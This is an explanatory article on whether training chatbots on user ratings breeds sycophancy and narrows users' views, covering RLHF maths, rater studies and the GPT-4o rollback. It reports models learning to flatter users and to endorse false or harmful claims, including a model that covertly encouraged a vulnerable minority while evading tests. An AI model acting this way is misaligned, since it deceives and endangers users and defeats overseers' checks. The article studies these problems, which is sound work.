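# Does training chatbots on user ratings narrow what users believe?

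## What is the suspected loop, and what would count as narrower views?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. After its first training, on vast quantities of text, a model can continue almost any passage but is an erratic assistant, so its developer adjusts it further. In one part of this adjustment, people look at the model's answers and say which they like, and the developer changes the model to produce more answers of that kind. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

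People may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If so, preference training would teach chatbots sycophancy, which means agreeing with or affirming the user beyond what the facts or sound judgement warrant. Users of the more agreeable chatbot might then grow surer of what they already thought and rate agreement higher still, and the next version, trained on those ratings, would agree even more. Some researchers fear the loop could end in lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a belief becoming dominant in a population and no longer yielding to contrary evidence.

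### How a rating becomes training data

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In the last step, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them without a person having to read them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

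The usual reward model rests on a short formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, it should get about 73% of the choices, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't include people's reasons, so a choice counts the same whether the answer won because it was accurate or because it was flattering. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy, which developers use because they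 cannot write down what people want from an answer.

After release the developer can start again. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect new comparisons on the current best model, train a new reward model on them and then a new language model. One such cycle of collecting ratings, training on them and releasing the result is a retraining round. (For InstructGPT itself most comparisons came from models that had only imitated the sample answers, so the repetition was more a possibility than a habit.)

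Here, a rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer is used in training. Many raters are paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues say their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. The task also varies among people who compare answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three public collections of such comparisons. In one, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. In another, visitors to an open website voted on answers to their own questions. In the third, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

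Ordinary users can be raters too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would attach a heart emoji to an answer. They assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, although only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI warns users that if they click thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if they have opted out of training in general. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when someone clicks, but this doesn't show that it trains on the rating. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could refer to annotators' choices, users' clicks or both.

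Users also influence which version of a model a company releases. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns before it launches an update. Even if these data aren't used to train the model, using them to help choose which version to release can favour agreeable models, just as training can.

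User ratings are never the only training signal. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its written rules of behaviour alongside whether users like an answer. In the Meta experiment, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. The extent to which a chatbot is trained on user ratings therefore varies, and it can change from one update to the next. For example, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days.

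### The four links

The loop consists of four links in sequence:

1. Ratings favour agreement. Raters score an answer higher because it sides with them, over and above its other merits.
2. Training raises agreement. The model that comes out of a retraining round is more sycophantic than the one that went in.
3. Agreement shifts beliefs. People who talk with the more agreeable chatbot end up holding different views, or holding the same views differently.
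4. Shifted beliefs alter later ratings, and alter them in a direction that rewards agreement more.

The claim needs all four links. If the first three hold but the fourth fails, chatbots would still be sycophantic and harden people's views, but the effect would not compound from one round of ratings to the next. If only the third fails, chatbots may grow more flattering with every release without changing what their users believe. The direction of the fourth link also matters, because users who tire of flattery and rate it lower would slow the process.

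Researchers know this general kind of loop from recommender systems, the older algorithms that pick videos or products. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Human-AI coevolution*: users' choices become training data, the trained system influences later choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. Direct evidence is scarce, they explain, because the available data typically record what users chose at one moment, without the recommendations that had influenced them, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Studying the loop would require data on choices, earlier recommendations and retraining for the same users over several rounds.

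### Three timescales

A chatbot can become more agreeable over an afternoon, a few weeks or several releases, but only the change across releases involves user ratings.

The model itself does not change during a conversation, but each answer depends on the conversation so far, including the user's insistence on a view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models in five-turn conversations with personas that held a set opinion. In 44.0% of the conversations, the model's verdict did not match the persona's at the start but matched it by the end. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found the same tendency to adopt the user's view over ten turns of rebuttals.

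Memory links one conversation with a user to the next. Many chatbots save a profile of the user, or past conversations, and add them to the model's input before it answers. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either those conversations or a profile distilled from them. With the profile, overly affirming answers to requests for personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation from a different persona also raised it, so information about the user cannot explain the whole effect. OpenAI reported cases in which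 memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad increase.

Each retraining round changes the model for everyone who uses it. These rounds are slow compared with conversations. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, and an update doesn't necessarily use new ratings.

The two shorter processes could harden a person's views even if nobody rated anything. Evidence for them is relevant to the third link because it helps show how much agreement users encounter, but it cannot show that retraining increases that agreement.

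### Why the loop runs through a population

In most training, the loop would run through all users' ratings combined, so a user who rewards the chatbot for agreeing does little to make it agree with them more. Most RLHF pipelines learn one shared reward model from everyone's ratings (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Using Context Is Not Enough*). In the Meta data, someone who had left ten hearts would have supplied one in ten thousand of the positive examples, which would hardly affect the chatbot they used next. Someone who has never rated anything gets the same new model as everyone else.

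Pooling ratings also averages users' preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the shared reward model gives both answers about the same score. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the formal answer, the formula above fits best when that answer scores $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ higher, and training then pushes the model towards the majority's answer for all 100.

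Developers could in principle train on each person's ratings separately, but *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out that each user supplies only a few comparisons, and a separate model fitted to so few mostly learns the quirks of those examples. As a compromise, personalised reward models share most of what they learn across users and adjust the score with information about each user, commonly by reading that user's past choices along with the new answer. The models do not yet use this history very well. When Wang and colleagues swapped the labels in a user's history, so that every rejected answer became the chosen one, the reward models kept their originally correct predictions about 86% of the time. Their own method, which converts each user's choices into a small set of weights, improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

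If such methods became standard, the loop could run between a chatbot and a single user. Qiu and colleagues describe the difference as one echo chamber for all users versus a small one for each. The fourth link is harder to satisfy under pooled training, because the average moves only if beliefs shift among enough of the people who rate, and in ways that do not cancel out. Where paid annotators supply most of the ratings, the annotators' own beliefs must change, either because they use chatbots themselves or because they pick up views from people who do. Annotators also follow written guidelines, which presumably leave them less room than a user with a heart button to reward agreement with their own opinions.

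### What "narrower" could mean

Suppose four people score their opinion of a tax on sugary drinks from −3 (firmly against) to +3 (firmly in favour), and their scores are −2, −1, +1 and +2. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean is 0, so the variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. After some months of using a chatbot, their opinions might have changed in several different ways.

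| What happened | Positions afterwards | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2, −1, +1, +2 | 2.5 |
| Polarisation | −3, −2, +2, +3 | 6.5 |
| Homogenisation | 0, 0, +1, +1 | 0.25 |
| Entrenchment without movement | −2, −1, +1, +2, each surer | 2.5 |
| Individual narrowing without movement | −2, −1, +1, +2, each open to less | 2.5 |

Polarisation means that views within a group move further apart, and homogenisation means that they become more alike. Entrenchment means that a person holds the same view more firmly or in a more extreme form. Individual narrowing means that a person considers or accepts a smaller range of positions. For example, someone at +1 on an opinion scale who would once have accepted anything from −1 to +3 might now accept only 0 to +2, and still answer +1 when asked.

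These outcomes can overlap. Everyone in the polarised group has also become entrenched, since each person now holds a more extreme form of their old view. People in the homogenised group may be no surer than before, and the person who moved from −2 to 0 may even have become more open-minded. Researchers therefore have to ask about more than position. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises an experiment that asked participants both how far they supported gun control and how certain they were.

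The two kinds of chatbot that people worry about would change the variance in opposite directions. If a chatbot that mirrors each user moves all four people one step further in the direction they already lean, the result is the polarised row, and the variance rises from 2.5 to 6.5. If a chatbot has the same slant of +1 for everybody and each person moves halfway towards it, they end at −0.5, 0, +1 and +1.5, and the variance falls from 2.5 to 0.625. In general, if everyone moves a fraction $a$ of the way to the same point, the variance is multiplied by $(1-a)^2$.

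Pooled training can produce either kind, even though it averages everyone's preferences. The reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, which often contains the user's opinion. If a supporter and an opponent of the tax each state their position and prefer the answer that sides with them, their ratings reward the same habit of agreeing with the user. A shared reward model can fit both sets of ratings by giving higher scores to answers that agree with the prompt. When prompts give no hint of the user's view, the scores reflect only the average preference, which favors the majority's slant.

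A real chatbot may well do some of both, and then the variance can be misleading. Suppose each of the four people moves away from 0 by half their distance from it and, at the same time, moves half the distance to +1. Together, these movements shift everyone up by half a step, to −1.5, −0.5, +1.5 and +2.5. All four have changed position and two have become more extreme, but the variance is still 2.5.

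## Why does training on ratings make a chatbot more agreeable?

Raters tend to prefer answers that side with the user, but the preference is small and varies with who is rating and what the user has said. A single round of retraining can make a chatbot more or less agreeable, and the mathematics of RLHF gives a condition for each outcome.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters chose an answer, all else equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most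 predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance by more than about 6%.

Some of this preference may be harmless, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model grade how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim warranted validation. The table gives their results for three collections of comparisons. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

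| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers posing as the user) | Chatbot Arena (visitors with their own questions) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many pairs in which both answers were equally validating, raters chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral claims, the case that matters most for sycophancy, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the answer that didn't validate the claim.

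One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's visitors were judging replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that training increases sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake tends to reward agreement with it. The last row of the table fits this conjecture, but the first row doesn't, because the overall preference was slightly stronger among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are riskier training data than paid annotators' choices, because people who click are nearly always rating a reply to themselves.

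Stored comparisons show which of two texts a rater picked, but users rate a chatbot after talking with it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three personas set by its standing instructions and a baseline with no persona instructions. The objective persona had to be respectful, judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona agreed even when it had grounds to doubt the user, and never told the user they were wrong. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the soft persona on 44.7% and the hard persona on 8.7%.

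Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to one persona each. The participants discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, and rated each conversation on five-point scales. For respect, the objective persona averaged 3.66 and the hard-sycophantic persona 4.47. The objective persona also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). After adjustment for topic and initial opinion, the objective persona scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect than every other persona.

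However, neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of benchmark questions (50% would be neutral). Users may therefore rate a chatbot lower for being less agreeable than current ones without rating it higher for being more agreeable. With about 50 people per persona, though, the study could have missed a modest difference. The objective persona was also told to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement.

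The objective persona may also have been less comfortable to talk to. People's confidence in their opinion fell after 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. The share who changed their opinion did not differ significantly between personas. In a second study, 198 other people revised emails with feedback from the same four personas, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either.

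Other experiments suggest that people like agreement. In work by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

### When do raters prefer the accurate answer?

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, compared an answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

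Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above an answer that agreed with the user's misconception, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time.

These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show how hard it is to spot a convincing falsehood, rather than how much people enjoy agreement. Both problems can push training towards sycophancy.

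### How does a preference become a reward gap?

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically what training does with such choices. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the error. Raters can favour one group over the other only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one.

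Suppose $P$ is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer $y_1$ over the correcting answer $y_0$. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a score difference of $\ln(P/(1-P))$. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on prompt $x$ by averaging this quantity over mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ over } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ over } y_0)}\right].$$

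They prove that if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, $B$ equals the reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time for every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, the gap is $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5.

Real choices won't follow the formula exactly, so the gap can be smaller than the bias. Shapira and colleagues show that this shortfall is at most $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With probabilities between 20% and 80% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.125, so a bias of 0.5 would still leave a gap of at least 0.375 in favour of agreement.

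### How does the gap change the model?

The developer now adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the model could end up producing only the few answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The best trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

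Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Training therefore changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give, multiplying the probability of a higher-scoring answer by a larger factor.

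Suppose that before training, 30 out of 100 answers agree with a false claim and 70 correct it, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Training at strength 1 multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ relative to the correcting ones, which turns 30 into about 49.5. The share that agrees rises to 49.5/(49.5 + 70), or about 41%. At strength 2, the multiplier is $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and the share is about 54%. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, the multiplier at strength 1 would be about 0.61 and the share would fall to about 21%.

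For a starting share $p$ and a reward gap $\Delta$, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + (1-p)}.$$

| Agreement before training | Gap +0.5, strength 1 | Gap +0.5, strength 2 | Gap −0.5, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 21% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The collections analysed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a preference slightly weaker than 62%. With their 59%, agreement at strength 1 would rise from 30% to 38%, and with 52%, to 32%. The 59% and 52% figures cover all claims, including valid ones, so they are only a rough guide to false claims. But even a weak preference can have a large effect. At strength 10, a gap of 0.5 would raise agreement from 30% to 98%.

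Training hardly changes the answers of a model that nearly always corrects the claim, as the first row of the table shows. For any given pair of average weights, the size of the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for such a model because it gives few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

A model can be sure of an answer when asked neutrally but become less sure when the user disagrees, so its confidence has to be measured on the prompt that contains the user's claim. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that when a user's objection named an alternative answer, most models that had gone through further training gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were less confident in. Knowing the right answer may therefore protect a model less than the first row suggests.

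### What does the calculation leave out?

The example assumes that all agreeing answers have the same score and that all correcting answers have the same score, but Shapira and colleagues' general result does not. It shows that agreement on a prompt rises exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this is roughly a comparison of the two groups' average scores. A few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether agreement rises when optimisation is strong.

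The difference can determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 62% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only once in 200 comparisons. The fawning answers lose so often that they get a very low score, which pulls the average for agreeing answers slightly below the average for corrections. Very weak optimisation would then reduce agreement. At strength 1, however, agreement would rise from 30% to 39%, because training would make the fawning answers very rare and the other agreeing answers more common.

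Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and an algorithm that finds the exact optimum. In practice, developers have limited comparisons and algorithms that only approach the optimum. Errors in the reward model can also let the score rise during training without producing answers that people prefer. The formula therefore gives the direction of one pressure on the model, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular chatbot will change.

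### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took quiz questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the scores favoured correction on most prompts.

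They next tested whether the gap predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N, in which a model generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation without retraining. A larger N produced more agreement on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less on the others. They also found that a model agreed more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

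The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the two sets may differ in warmth, confidence or length as well as in agreement. Part of the measured gap could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. This is less of a problem for the best-of-N test because the model wrote those answers without such instructions, although the scores may still have favoured an encouraging tone.

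### Do models become more agreeable after preference training?

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when they used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses from an earlier model (best-of-N selection), the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

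In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured this starting point in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers just before preference training, when the models had already learned to imitate sample answers, and just after it.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
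|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four of the nine comparisons, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. OLMo 3's agreement with stated opinions rose by another 11.7 points in a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by checking them instead of predicting what people prefer.

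Most of the sycophancy was in place once the models had been trained to imitate sample answers. Yao and colleagues tested 13 copies of models from five families and likewise found that every copy trained beyond the base model dropped answers when the user objected. They found this behavior largely absent from base models, but Yang and colleagues measured high rates there too. The two teams used different tests, and base models are hard to score because they often produce malformed answers.

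This evidence weakens the claim that ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but ratings may still contribute. Yang and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to sycophantic behaviour. In all three models' preference data, it leaned more towards sycophancy for the preferred answers than for the rejected ones. They also note that a sizable portion of the sample answers came from more advanced models, which had been through preference training themselves. A new model could learn agreement from these answers that raters had rewarded in an older one. The results also come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and the particular comparisons their developers used, so they are weak evidence about a large chatbot trained on its users' clicks.

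An increase in agreement after training doesn't have to come from people's preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria. Criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness or empathy led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

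### Could developers correct the reward?

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement above its starting level:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, exactly the reward gap, and agreement stays at 30%. If the scores already favour correction, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. Among all the models that meet the condition, the corrected one stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of what raters legitimately preferred.

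The paper does not test this correction, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Using the penalty in training requires a detector that can identify false claims by users and answers that endorse them. But users often imply their views, and an answer can endorse a claim by leaving out the objections. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect detector would only hold agreement at its starting level, so a model that had learned flattery from its sample answers would keep flattering users.

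## Does agreement keep growing with each round of retraining?

A single round of preference training can raise agreement, but the loop depends on that rise continuing, or at least surviving the next round. That depends partly on which model the developer starts each round from. One round multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ the optimisation strength. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the odds are multiplied by $e^{k\beta\Delta}$ after $k$ rounds. If each round starts from the original model, the multiplier applies only once, regardless of the number of rounds. The table continues the earlier example, with 30% agreement at the start, a gap of 0.5 and a strength of 1.

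| Rounds completed | Each round starts from the previous model | Each round starts from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 10 | 98% | 41% |

The table applies when raters' preferences stay the same. In the middle column, agreement keeps growing even if nobody's beliefs change. In the right-hand column, it can grow after the first round only if the reward gap widens, for instance because users' views have shifted and they now reward agreement more. The loop therefore depends much more heavily on its fourth link if the developer restarts each time.

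### What happens when models train on their own answers?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared the two starting points experimentally. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on a few examples of one of seven traits: sycophancy, mystical bliss, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which they induced with examples of risky financial advice. Each seeded model then produced training data for a successor, which did the same for the next, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

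In the first set of runs, each new model learned to imitate the previous model's answers to requests for advice. Every cycle restarted from the original model, so a trait could pass on only through the answers. Traits mostly faded or held steady, and the bliss trait lasted 20 cycles without fading when there was enough data. Sycophancy rose in a few runs, but this depended heavily on chance. When Roe and colleagues repeated those runs with new random seeds, sycophancy rose again in 5 of 40, and in none of 40 when they also retrained the seeded model.

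Amplification usually damaged the models, which the researchers see as a natural safeguard. Hopeless models ended up repeating apologies, and superstitious ones produced rows of emojis. The sycophantic models are a worrying exception. They stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, so a developer would take much longer to notice the problem.

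In the second set, the models wrote standalone documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how chatbot text spreads online and ends up in later training data. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. These trials covered bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia, so they offer no direct evidence about sycophancy.

The third set used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The chosen answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous model, traits reliably grew over a wide range of settings. Bliss and superstitious optimism rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow. In the one configuration where they did,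 the growth stopped after the second cycle.

These results fit the table, but with a large qualification. The DPO runs covered bliss, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and misalignment, but not sycophancy, and they had no users, real or simulated. Instead, a fixed rule always preferred the latest model's answer, regardless of content. In the loop, that steady pressure would have to come from users, and Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The runs were also small, using a 4-billion-parameter model and, in the main experiments, 40 to 160 pairs per cycle.

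### What if simulated users do the rating?

An older experiment used raters that responded to what the answers said. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the latest model and rated the conversations, and the researchers then trained the model on those ratings.

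In one setting, users asked political questions that hinted at their own opinions. The model's agreement was already high, and it rose further until the model endorsed even the most extreme views. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs, and rated it positively if it supported them. The original model had been through safety training and almost always behaved well in this setting. Within a few rounds of retraining, it was encouraging the users, and it became more extreme as training continued.

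Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Pooling users' ratings therefore protects less than it might seem to, because a shared model can learn to treat a recognisable minority differently even when that minority is too small to change the average answer much.

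Standard sycophancy tests often missed the change because the trained models scored about the same as before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that real users would not rate this way in every setting, but consider it plausible that at least certain minorities would. The simulated users' opinions also stayed fixed from round to round. The experiment therefore demonstrates the second link under favourable conditions. When ratings consistently reward agreement, repeated training can push a model well past mild flattery.

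### What happened with GPT-4o?

The best-known case in a deployed chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably increased it further.

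A small change in how the signals are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreeing answers, while the click signal scores agreeing answers 1 point above corrections. Corrections lead by 0.05 points if clicks make up 30% of the total (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1), but agreement leads by 0.1 if clicks make up 40%.

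OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. A preference for agreement could have influenced the outcome twice, first through the clicks used in training and then through the test used to approve the release.

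Over the following weekend, the company concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

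The episode is good evidence that one round of retraining can make a widely used chatbot more agreeable. But OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and because it changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much user ratings contributed. There is also no second round to examine, because the company withdrew the model within days.

### What happened over fifteen rounds at Meta?

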